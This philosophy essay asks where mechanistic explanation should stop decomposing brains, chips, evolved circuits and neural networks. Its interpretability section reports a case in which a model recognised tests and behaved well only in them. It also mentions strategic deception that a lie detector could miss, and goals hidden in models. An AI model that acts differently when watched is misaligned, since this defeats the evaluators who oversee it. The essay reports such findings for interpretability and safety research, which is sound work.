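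Even with a perfect test of which parts belong to a mechanism, we would still need a rule for where to stop decomposing it. The explanation of the worm's retreat also includes the receptors on its neurons and the sodium ions that flow into them. These are active when the neurons are, and interfering with them would presumably stop the worm backing up, so they belong to the mechanism for much the same reasons as ALML. Craver and colleagues define levels only within a particular mechanism, by the relation of its parts to the whole, so there is no single layer of parts across the whole body at which every analysis could end. Mechanists usually say that researchers in a field stop at the parts they have no interest in decomposing further, which makes the stopping point depend on their interests as well as on the hardware.

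### Is the neuron simple enough?

The physics student can stop at a resistor partly because it does something simple. A real neuron is more complicated than the simple one suggested by artificial neural networks, which adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured the difference by finding how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one cell.

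The cell was itself a very detailed simulation, based on a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron, from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. It included the cell's dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other neurons. The researchers gave the simulated cell random inputs and recorded when it fired, to the nearest millisecond. They then trained networks to predict the firing from the same inputs.

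They began with a much simpler model, the "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up inputs that fade with time and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit, meaning one unit between input and output, could imitate it. Ordinary networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, could not fit the layer 5 cell at any depth or width the researchers tried. A temporally convolutional network, which applies the same weights at successive moments, could fit it but needed seven layers.

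| Simulated cell | Network that imitated it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1 hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 cell | 7 layers of 128 channels | 0.991 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 hidden units | 0.991 |

The accuracy is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired than to one in which it did not. Guessing would give 0.5.

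The last row comes from removing NMDA receptors. The current through an NMDA receptor depends on the local voltage, and therefore on the activity of neighbouring synapses, and it lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the effect of an input depends on which other inputs arrive nearby and when. Without these receptors, one hidden layer was enough, although a single hidden unit still was not.

A smaller experiment used one dendritic branch with nine synapses in a model of a mouse cell. Four hidden units were enough to imitate the branch. One unit responded more strongly when inputs arrived in sequence from the far end of the branch towards the cell body, so even a single branch is sensitive to order.

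The number seven is approximate. The version published in 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers, and *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, a later study, notes that the imitation was already almost as good with four. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound because their training may have missed a smaller network. The number of layers also depends on what the network has to reproduce. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes work from 2003 in which Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel needed only two layers, and notes that earlier studies of this sort imitated a cell's average firing rate rather than individual spikes.

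These results are strong evidence against treating a cortical neuron as one unit of an artificial network. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, equates one cell with roughly 600 to 900 such units. The results are weaker evidence that the neuron is not a primitive. By Block's definition, a primitive's output can depend on its input in very complicated ways, as long as the explanation of how it works belongs to another science. The explanation here is largely about voltages and receptors, which sounds like physiology.

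The seven layers also don't correspond to seven steps inside the cell. The network was trained to match the cell's outputs for the same inputs, so it is at best weakly equivalent to the cell, in Pylyshyn's sense. An artificial network might need several layers to approximate a process that happens all at once in a dendrite.

The case for decomposing the neuron further depends more on its dendritic branches. The 2021 version suggests thinking of a branch as matching its inputs against a set of patterns in space and time. If that is a good description, branches perform operations on information, the cell combines their results, and a psychologist who stops at the neuron stops one level too soon. But the researchers used random inputs, so they learned what the cell could compute. It is still unknown which of these abilities the brain uses.

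### A chip with every part known

Nobody is sure what the brain's basic parts are or exactly what they do. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a virtually identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors were connected. This was enough to simulate the voltage on every wire while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

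Engineers already understand the chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the result switches on other circuits, such as the one that does arithmetic. That circuit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to a description like this.

They first disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 that affected only some of the games. Some of these were needed by just one game, but they belong to circuits such as adders, which do the same simple job whatever game is running. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a transistor needed only by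 Donkey Kong was specialized for that game.

The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, as a neuron in the visual system might, but the five that Jonas and Kording show have no direct role in setting that brightness. Granger causality, a statistical method for detecting influence between regions, correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its running results. But it also found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors in six patterns picked out two real signals, the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory, but these do not explain how the chip adds.

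The simulation ran, so the complete list of parts and connections was sufficient in Palmer and Kimchi's sense. But the list did not show which groups of transistors form an adder, or that there are adders at all. The physics student is better off mainly because the box is small. With five components, a correct circuit is more or less an explanation, but with 3,510, somebody has to divide the circuit into larger units and work out what they do.

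Mechanists have a partial defence. Craver's revised test would not have accepted a Donkey Kong transistor, because it also requires that stimulating the part produce the behaviour, and switching on one transistor is very unlikely to start a game. But the test would not have ruled out the transistor either, and it does not specify which transistors to consider together.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge limits to the comparison between the chip and a brain. Brains are noisy, work in parallel and can compensate for damage, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. The experiments were also crude, because starting up a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. They think disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. This is a substantial concession, because good experimenters try to isolate one function.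 But Jonas and Kording reply that it is extremely difficult to find behaviour that uses only one aspect of the brain.

*Neuroscience needs behavior* uses the study to support a broader argument that examining the processors may not be the best way to discover the processes that govern behaviour. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* gives a more hopeful view of the chip. Researchers could study it one module at a time, describe what each module does and then use the wiring diagram to combine the descriptions. Doing the same for the brain is difficult because nobody knows what its modules are, or whether it has the kind of hierarchy that would make such a summary possible.

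Jonas and Kording mention artificial neural networks as another system that researchers are trying to reverse-engineer. These networks are closer to the chip than to the brain, because a researcher with access to one can read every weight, record every activation and remove any unit. The researcher still has to find out which parts work together and what they do.

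## The view that the stopping point depends on the question

On this view, which is a form of pluralism, the right place to stop decomposing a chip or a mind depends on what one wants to explain or change. Someone who wants to know how the MOS 6502 adds two numbers needs a description of its adders, and a list of its 3,510 transistors is little help. But if one particular chip gives wrong sums, explaining why may require finding the one transistor that has failed.

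Pluralism is different from the philosopher William Lycan's 1987 claim that "software" and "hardware" are relative terms, because whatever counts as structure at one level is also a function that something at a lower level performs. Lycan could be right even if every analysis of the mind ought to end in the same place, just as "upstairs" is a relative term but a building still has a ground floor, whatever anyone is interested in. Pluralism could be true even of a machine with one sharp line between its program and its circuits, because a programmer fixing a bug and an engineer replacing a burnt-out part would still stop on different sides of that line.

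### Function and structure as relative terms

*An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities* (Johnson, 2009) describes Lycan's main example, an invented face recogniser. A "viewpoint locator" works out whether a face is in left profile, right profile or facing forward. An "analyser" then encodes its features, a "librarian" looks for a match in memory, and a "public relations officer" arranges for the name to be spoken. The analyser consists of a projector, which lays a grid over the face, and a scanner, which turns each square into a 0 or a 1. The scanner contains a light meter, which contains photosensitive chemicals.

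The scanner is part of the analyser's structure, but it also has a job, which the light meter helps it do. Whether it is hardware or software therefore depends on whether one compares it with the analyser or the light meter. Lycan adds that talk of purpose fades gradually at lower levels. A librarian obviously has a job, whereas a photosensitive chemical hardly seems to, and there is no single step at which psychology becomes chemistry.

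Johnson objects that the move from psychology to nerve cells is not a step down. Cells are made of molecules, and molecules are made of atoms. But "carrier of hereditary information", "gene" and "segment of DNA" are three descriptions of the same thing, not of a whole and its parts. Johnson thinks that psychological capacities are likewise a way of describing what cells and molecules do. A theorist can divide a capacity into smaller capacities, but getting to neurons requires a different kind of move, identifying the physical parts that have those capacities.

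McClamrock noticed something similar in computers, where redescribing "set the carry digit" as "store the register" drops the context without dividing anything. If Johnson is right, dividing a capacity really differs from identifying its physical parts, and Lycan's single hierarchy obscures the difference. But this difference does not determine where to stop. One theorist might match the whole librarian to a network of cells, while another might first divide the librarian into five smaller capacities and match each of those.

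### Where scientists stop asking

In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) say that scientific explanations in practice "bottom out" in components that a scientist, research group or field accepts as fundamental enough, or at least as unproblematic.

One of their examples is how a neuron depolarises. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. A spreading electrical change repels the positive charges on corkscrew-shaped parts of a protein in the cell's membrane. These parts rotate and open a channel. Hairpin bends in the protein then move into the channel, where their pattern of charges lets sodium ions flow into the cell, making the inside positive. The explanation stops at things that turn and that attract or repel one another, without using quantum theory to explain the chemical bonds that hold the protein together.

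Neurobiologists who study the behaviour of whole animals stop at a much higher level. The accepted stopping places also change over time. In the seventeenth century, explanations ended with activities like pushing and colliding, and later scientists added chemical, electrical and energetic ones. An early account of how cells order the amino acids in a protein relied mainly on geometrical fit, but was replaced by one that relied mainly on weak hydrogen bonds.

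This convincingly describes where scientists stop, but it gives little guidance on where they should stop, since a whole field can stop too soon. Machamer and colleagues remark in passing that anomalies rarely drive biologists below the level of molecules, and this may offer a better guide. It suggests that a field has good reason to decompose a component when the component doesn't behave as the explanation requires. The stopping point would then be provisional, but not a matter of taste.

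The stopping point can also vary within a field, because levels, as Craver describes them in *Levels* (2015), exist only within a particular mechanism. He gives the example of a rat learning its way through a maze. A type of receptor helps strengthen connections between cells in the hippocampus. The strengthened connections help the hippocampus form a map of the maze, and the map helps the rat learn. Within this mechanism, the receptor is at a lower level than the hippocampus. But the hippocampus is neither above nor below the filtering units of a kidney, which belong to a different mechanism. Even within the hippocampus, a cell may be a component of some activities and not of others.

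What counts as a component depends on what one is trying to explain. Craver gives the example of a player on a championship pool team. The player's arm muscles contribute to the winning shot, but the player's hair does not, even though it is also part of the player. Once one has chosen to explain the shot, however, it is a matter of fact which parts contribute to it, and tests such as mutual manipulability can help identify them.

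Even within one mechanism, a theorist has to decide how far to decompose each branch separately, because choosing a level does not settle where to stop on every branch. For Craver, two components of a mechanism are at the same level only in the weak sense that neither is part of the other. By this standard, the hippocampus is at the same level as both the rat's eye and a single cell in that eye. An explanation of how the rat learns the maze might go down to receptors in the hippocampus and leave the eye whole.

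### Is there one true decomposition of a neural network?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply these ideas to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks do by finding the mechanisms inside them. Researchers in this field often look for features. A feature can be a property of the input that a network represents, such as being a curve, or the internal pattern that represents it. Some researchers write about finding the "true" features or "carving neural networks at their joints". Williams and colleagues call the assumption behind such phrases "the One True Decomposition".

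The assumption that there is only one correct set of features affects how researchers interpret their results. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool, is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. When researchers enlarge the dictionary, several narrower latents may replace a broad one, an effect called feature splitting. This is a problem if the assumption is true, but it matters much less if different dictionaries can suit different purposes.

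The view that the stopping point depends on the question starts from the fact that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. One account of a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, and another can explain that firing in terms of ion channels. Neither account is more mechanistic or more real than the other. Which one matters depends on the researcher's goal, which for a neural network might be to control its outputs, to understand how it generalises or to detect deception. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models that cut across one another and serve different aims. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

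The argument moves too quickly from mechanisms inside other mechanisms to models that divide the same system in ways that do not nest. Descriptions of a neuron and of its ion channels do not conflict, because the channels are parts of the neuron, and someone who believes in one true structure can accept both as levels of it. But two ways of dividing the same activations into features may well conflict if each is supposed to identify the parts that the network actually uses. The existence of levels in biology is no reason to think that both could be right.

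Pluralism does help answer a blunter criticism. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, call the whole approach reductionist and doubt that it suits modern AI. In their view, an AI model is a complex system with huge numbers of components, countless weak connections between them, and properties that a few of those components would not have. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists try to explain behavior by measuring each neuron's contribution.

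Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a short explanation of an advanced model has to leave things out. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model itself could probably be much smaller. They expect a short explanation to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

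Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to disappointing results. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather begin with patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can already amplify or suppress to change how a model behaves.

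Williams and colleagues reply that a mechanistic approach need not treat lower levels as more important or more real, so interpretability researchers can dismiss the charge of reductionism. This is correct, and it suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A pattern across many neurons that affects what a model does could be a component of a mechanism by Craver's standards.

But the reply doesn't address the argument about size, which applies to short explanations at any level. A better answer is that explaining one behaviour doesn't require summarising the whole model. A programmer can understand how a huge program sorts a list without being able to describe all of it in a paragraph. This is possible because programmers write programs in fairly separate pieces, but a trained network may not have such pieces.

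### Usefulness as a test

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would instead judge methods by how well they did on "proxy tasks", which give measurable feedback on progress towards a larger aim. One such task is to discover a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

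The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured its progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a network's activations from a limited number of latents. The errors got smaller, but it was unclear how small they needed to be, or what a given error meant for anyone using the tool. The team learned more from testing the autoencoders on tasks. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few latents would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of data, and this turned out to be largely false. Sparse autoencoders were still good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

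The team's main example of success comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a pattern of activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method. The researchers' understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was sufficient for their purpose.

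This approach comes with a stopping rule. The team advises researchers to try the simplest methods first and to use more complicated ones only if those fail, so they can stop analysing the network once they have solved the task. How well this rule works depends on the task. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly says that it should lie. Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

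A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to debugging with print statements, each of which gives a little information that may be misleading. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which can quickly reveal several false assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, and argues that researchers who don't know why a fix works won't know when it is about to stop working.

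Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. They can write an explanation of when a feature should be active, replace the real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and see whether the network still performs as well. According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

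One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable, because being certain of the answer to even one question about a network would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could make the answer wrong. If Gao would settle for strong but fallible evidence, the commenter saw little reason to call the project "ambitious" rather than "pragmatic". A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made the opposite complaint, that people can hardly ever predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work that way in advance.

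A pluralist can say that the two teams want to answer different questions. Finding out whether an intervention changes a model's behavior in today's tests takes less detail than finding out whether it would work on a model that nobody has built. But Gao's argument reveals a problem with pluralism. An analysis that stops at the right level for the current question may be useless for a later one, and researchers don't know what that later question will be. This is a good reason to analyze in more detail than the current task requires, though it does not show which level should be the last.

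Some questions call for less detail than is available. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want a theory that predicts broad statistics of how networks learn, such as how their performance improves as they get larger. They hope it will be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology. Here physics is the coarser description, and a complete catalogue of a network's circuits would not provide it.

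### How much detail makes a difference

Even if the right level depends on the question, the choice of stopping point need not be arbitrary. One way to choose is by proportionality, a principle the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992. Under this principle, an explanation should cite the cause that includes all the detail that makes a difference to the effect, and no more.

Yablo's example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at something scarlet. "It pecked because the thing was red" gives the right amount of detail. Saying that the thing was scarlet is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, and saying that it was coloured is too general, since the pigeon would have ignored green. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* has a similar example, in which a 32-pound picture falls off the wall because it weighs more than 20 pounds, and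 its exact weight doesn't matter.

James Woodward adapted the principle to a theory in which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. By this standard, the scarlet colour is a cause too, because changing it to green would have stopped the pigeon from pecking. But an explanation that mentions only red makes it clearer what would have happened with other colours.

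Proportionality suggests that decomposition should stop when finer detail would make no difference to what one is trying to explain. A psychologist who wants to predict only whether someone doing the memory search will say "yes" can stop at "compare", because it doesn't matter how the person compares two items as long as the comparisons come out the same. If the psychologist wants to know why comparing faces takes longer than comparing digits, the steps inside the comparison matter. Explaining why alcohol slows the search may require some physiology.

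Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation*, notes that philosophers have found it hard to state proportionality clearly and consistently. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's version depends on which variables, or sets of alternatives, someone chose beforehand. Suppose the alternatives are scarlet and cyan, a greenish blue. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so switching between them changes whether it pecks, just as switching between red and not red does. The rule then gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet".

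One could require the alternatives to cover every possibility, but the rule would then favour explanations that are too general. Suppose that stimulating the pigeon's brain would also make it peck. "Red or not red" now leaves out something that makes a difference, so the rule favours "red or brain stimulation", and then an even longer list. The explanation eventually becomes that the pigeon pecked because something happened that makes pigeons peck, which explains almost nothing.

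The best reply has two parts. First, in the later version of his theory, Woodward compares the available variables and prefers the one that captures more of how the effect depends on its causes. "Red or not red" allows predictions about crimson and green, while "scarlet or cyan" does not. A list of exact shades would allow the same predictions, but once we know whether something is red, its shade makes no further difference, so we can leave it out. Second, in Woodward's theory an explanation should identify changes that would have led to a different result. "It was red" does this and covers every shade of red, while "something happened that makes pigeons peck" identifies no such change.

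This reply works for the pigeon, but people's choices still matter. Somebody has to think of the variables before anyone can use the rule to compare them, and which changes are worth identifying depends partly on which ones people can make. People may also want less detail than proportionality recommends. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* gives the example of "smoking causes lung cancer", which people often prefer to a more precise statement about how much someone smokes, although the amount surely makes a difference.

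Pluralism therefore permits stopping points, but only for questions precise enough to determine what would make a difference and under what conditions. It cannot supply the single list of basic operations for all of psychology that Pylyshyn hoped to provide. But it does allow that two psychologists asking the same question can disagree about where to stop, and that an experiment can show one of them is wrong.

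Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of level as a hypothesis, because researchers tend to assume that a phenomenon is organised at whatever level their method gave a promising result. Hu and colleagues want researchers to state exactly what they are explaining and then check the neighbouring levels. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still read information about a task from the population's activity after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for it, so anyone who had studied only those neurons would have missed the information carried by the rest. In artificial networks, though, researchers have also found single units that respond to recognisable things and change the network's behaviour when manipulated, so the coarser level is not always better.

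## The view that some systems have no line between computation and physics

Pluralists let the question being asked determine where to stop, but they still assume that the system has suitable places to stop, below which physical details affect the rest of the system only through their results. Engineers design computers to have such places. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, locates the boundary at the processor's instruction set, the list of operations it can carry out. A program translated into machine code uses only operations on this list, and chip designers can build those operations however they like.

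Nobody designed an instruction set for the brain, and some philosophers and scientists conclude that it has no line between computation and physics. A theorist who stops at some set of basic operations and leaves their workings to physiology may therefore be leaving out part of the computation. The clearest example of a system without such a line is a small electronic circuit.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

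*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that a computer designed by trial and error on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell could act as a simple logic gate and was connected only to its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits specified what the 100 cells did and how signals passed between them.

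The circuit had to tell two tones apart. Its input was a voltage that switched at either 1 or 10 kilohertz, and its output was supposed to settle at 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal takes only a few nanoseconds to pass through a cell, so the cells had to distinguish intervals about 100,000 times longer than their delays. Many people thought the task would be impossible.

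The computer began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, and the computer made the other 49 by recombining and mutating strings, favouring those with high scores. In the first generation, the best circuit produced a constant 5 volts whichever tone it received. After 220 generations, the best one was basically copying its input to its output. By about generation 4,100, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no visible errors. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

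Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. Only about half had any path of connections to the output. Next, a program held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change if the circuit still worked. That left 32 cells, but some had no path to the output. One sent the result of its logic function nowhere, yet holding that result constant severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

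The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly across the roughly 10°C range it had experienced while evolving, but when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. The circuit had no clock, so it could measure time only by how quickly its components responded, which changes with temperature.

Thompson also suspected that the circuit might fail on another chip of the same model, because no two chips have exactly the same delays. The 1997 paper reports a milder test, in which the circuit was moved to a different region of the same chip. Its performance fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation was within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations brought performance back to perfect. So the circuit depended on the piece of silicon it evolved on, but further evolution could quickly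 adapt it to another.

### Why the gate diagram fails

A diagram of logic gates treats every voltage as a 0 or a 1. This works on an ordinary chip because designers avoid arrangements that would make it false. A gate is a few transistors that amplify strongly, so its output normally sits at one extreme or the other. The evolutionary procedure was not constrained to keep it there. It connected gates in loops where the voltages could vary continuously, and Thompson wrote that the gates "are not being used to 'do' logic". Some of the early circuits produced oscillations faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1.

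The diagram therefore describes the wrong states and leaves out whatever the unconnected cells were doing. This problem is worse than the one Jonas and Kording had with the MOS 6502, because that chip's wiring diagram was enough to simulate it.

A finer description would have to replace the 0s and 1s with continuous voltages and include every stray influence. Thompson says that anyone designing such a circuit on paper would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon. Those equations would presumably predict what the circuit does, but they would be equations of electronics, and it is hard to see what information most of the voltages would carry. There might be a useful intermediate description in which, say, one group of cells acts as a slow timer and another reads it. Thompson does not identify one, though that is only weak evidence that none exists.

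The circuit can still be described at the coarsest informational level. Its input is the frequency of a tone, and its output indicates whether the tone is high or low. This description holds even for tones the circuit never received while evolving. At its usual temperature, it outputs a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kilohertz and a steady 0 volts for any tone below 1.6 kilohertz. By Block's criterion, the whole circuit might be one primitive processor, since the explanation of how it works belongs to electronics. McClamrock had allowed that a system could have no algorithmic levels at all, and this circuit may be an example.

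So the line between computation and physics runs around the whole circuit rather than around the individual gates, even though the manufacturer sold them as gates. This is tolerable for a device with one simple job. If an entire brain were like this, psychologists would have nothing to describe between stimulus and response, and the behaviourism that Block accepts for primitive processors would be true of people.

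### The case for brains

Thompson explains why engineers end up with cleaner systems. To make a design manageable, they divide it into parts that they can understand, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. Evolution can do without such restrictions because it does not have to understand its products. The argument that brains have no line can be put like this:

1. An analysis can stop at a set of operations, and leave the rest to physics, only if the physical details affect the rest of the system solely through the results of those operations.
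2. Engineers restrict the interactions between components to make this true of computers.
3. Nothing forced evolution to restrict interactions in the brain in the same way.
4. Neuroscientists keep finding influences that bypass the operations theorists have proposed.
5. So the brain has no set of operations at which an analysis can stop.

*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao 2022) gives the most detailed support for the fourth step, although its target is multiple realizability. In 1980 Pylyshyn imagined replacing brain cells with chips that had the same inputs and outputs, and expected the person to go on speaking as before. Cao thinks such stories greatly underestimate what a cell does. Neurons fire, but they also respond to diffusing chemicals such as nitric oxide, and to astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that directly control some behaviours in fruit flies. A neuron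 also changes its own future responses, which Cao counts as part of its output. The unit that matters may sometimes be a single dendrite, as the single-neuron simulations also suggested. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal. Cao argues that evolution has entangled the brain's metabolism with its handling of information, and that the more jobs a part has, the fewer materials could do all of them.

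This claim covers everything a brain does in ordinary life. Cao is agnostic, or even optimistic, about reproducing very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer biological properties matter there. This concedes a lot to psychologists, since a laboratory test of memory search measures that kind of capacity under those kinds of conditions.

In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic and Aru defend a stronger view, which they call biological computationalism. They argue that the brain combines discrete spikes with continuous chemical and electrical fields, that its processes affect one another across scales, and that its limited energy shapes how it computes. According to Research in Estonia (2026), this coupling has no "clean interfaces". Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* quotes their slogan, "the substrate is the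 algorithm".

Taken literally, the slogan implies that no two people could use the same method to subtract, because no two brains are physically alike. A weaker reading, that the brain's physics limits which algorithms it can run, is much more plausible, but Marr had already accepted that the choice of algorithm depends partly on the hardware. The energy budget doesn't add much either. A phone's battery limits what its software can do, but programmers can still describe the software without mentioning the battery.

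In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton describes machines that would lack the usual boundary between computation and physics. He contrasts digital computers, which can run exactly the same model on different machines, with low-power analog hardware that learns to exploit the quirks of one particular device. Hinton calls this "mortal computation", because the learned knowledge dies with the hardware. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) traces the quirks to small manufacturing variations. Learning can work around them, but the resulting network is specialised for its own device. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, develop Hinton's idea into a general framework for biological and artificial systems.

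Hinton does not think mortality makes a system smarter. A mortal computer can pass on its knowledge only by having a newer one imitate its outputs, which is slow. Thousands of copies of a digital model can train on different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes.

A computation that nobody can copy to another machine may still be easy to describe. For example, two analog devices might recognise handwritten digits by the same steps, such as finding the strokes and then checking how they join, even though each device's learned settings would be useless in the other. Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton's idea of mortal computation. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that an outside programmer doesn't fully know. On the second, it relies on physical properties that no Turing machine has. Only the second reading gives a reason to think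 the line between computation and physics might not exist, since the first just makes it hard to find.

The fifth step of the argument doesn't follow from the other four anyway. If an influence bypasses spikes, an analysis should not stop at spikes, but it might still be able to stop at a somewhat finer set of operations that includes the release and detection of nitric oxide.

### Explanation and consciousness

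Much of this literature is about whether machines could be conscious, which is a different question. Milinkovic and Aru ask what kind of physical system could have experiences. Cao explicitly sets consciousness aside and asks only whether something physically different could have the brain's functional organisation. Pelczar contrasts Cao with Block in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. Block thinks that biology contributes something to consciousness apart from its function, whereas Cao thinks that biology matters only because nothing else could perform the same functions.

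Block's views show that answering one of the two questions doesn't settle the other. He thinks cognitive scientists can ignore whether a gate contains an electromagnet or a cat, but he can still deny that a machine with the right program would feel anything. Someone else could hold that the brain has no line between computation and physics and still think that a sufficiently detailed electronic copy of it would be conscious.

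Kleiner combines the questions in a short proof that if consciousness is a computation, and some animal is conscious but cannot be programmed, then consciousness must be a mortal computation. Kleiner assumes that a system can run a programmable computation only if it can perform the basic operations from which programmers build that computation. This seems too strict, because a mechanical cash register cannot carry out a modern processor's instruction set, but a programmer can still write down the procedure it uses to add.

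### Abstraction and noise

The account of functional organisation in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) can be used to build a general reply. Chalmers concludes that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious one, at a fine enough grain, has the same kind of experiences, but the account is useful even without that conclusion. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on earlier states and on inputs. It need not mention what anything is made of. If nitric oxide makes a difference, a theorist can add a variable for its concentration, and if two cells interact through their power supply, the theorist can add that interaction too.

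This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that some causal influences cannot be described abstractly, but it does not show that there is a useful place to stop decomposing. For Thompson's circuit, the description that included every influence might be the electronics itself. Cao can also accept the reply. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle allows that the laws of nature might let only neurons, glia and similar materials realise the necessary organisation.

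An argument from noise goes further and gives a reason to expect that much of the detail can be left out. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, concede that the brain is probably chaotic. Even three connected neurons can be chaotic, and tiny errors in a model of a chaotic system grow until the model no longer matches the original. But the brain is also noisy, and meaningful states still develop in it. If a model's errors were smaller than the noise, its behaviour would be practically indistinguishable from something the brain might have done. Similarly, a person searching their memory can find the 2 in the list today and again tomorrow, even though the molecules in their brain will have moved.

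The argument is convincing about the exact positions of molecules but less so about their types and amounts. Thompson's circuit tolerated some noise and a 10°C range of temperatures, yet relied on interactions missing from its diagram. Small effects can also add up. In one corner of the circuit, holding one of certain cells constant made too little difference for the automatic tests to detect, but holding all of them constant did obvious damage. Similarly, a model of the brain could go badly wrong by leaving out many influences that are each weaker than the noise. Some small disturbances also matter by themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed.

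Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who draws a different conclusion from the brain's robustness. Living cells keep working while their material constantly changes, so the patterns that matter may appear only at a middle scale, like the spiral of a tornado. Cao agrees that descriptions at that scale would be valuable, but appears less confident that any of them fit physically different systems.

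### How much detail a brain emulation needs

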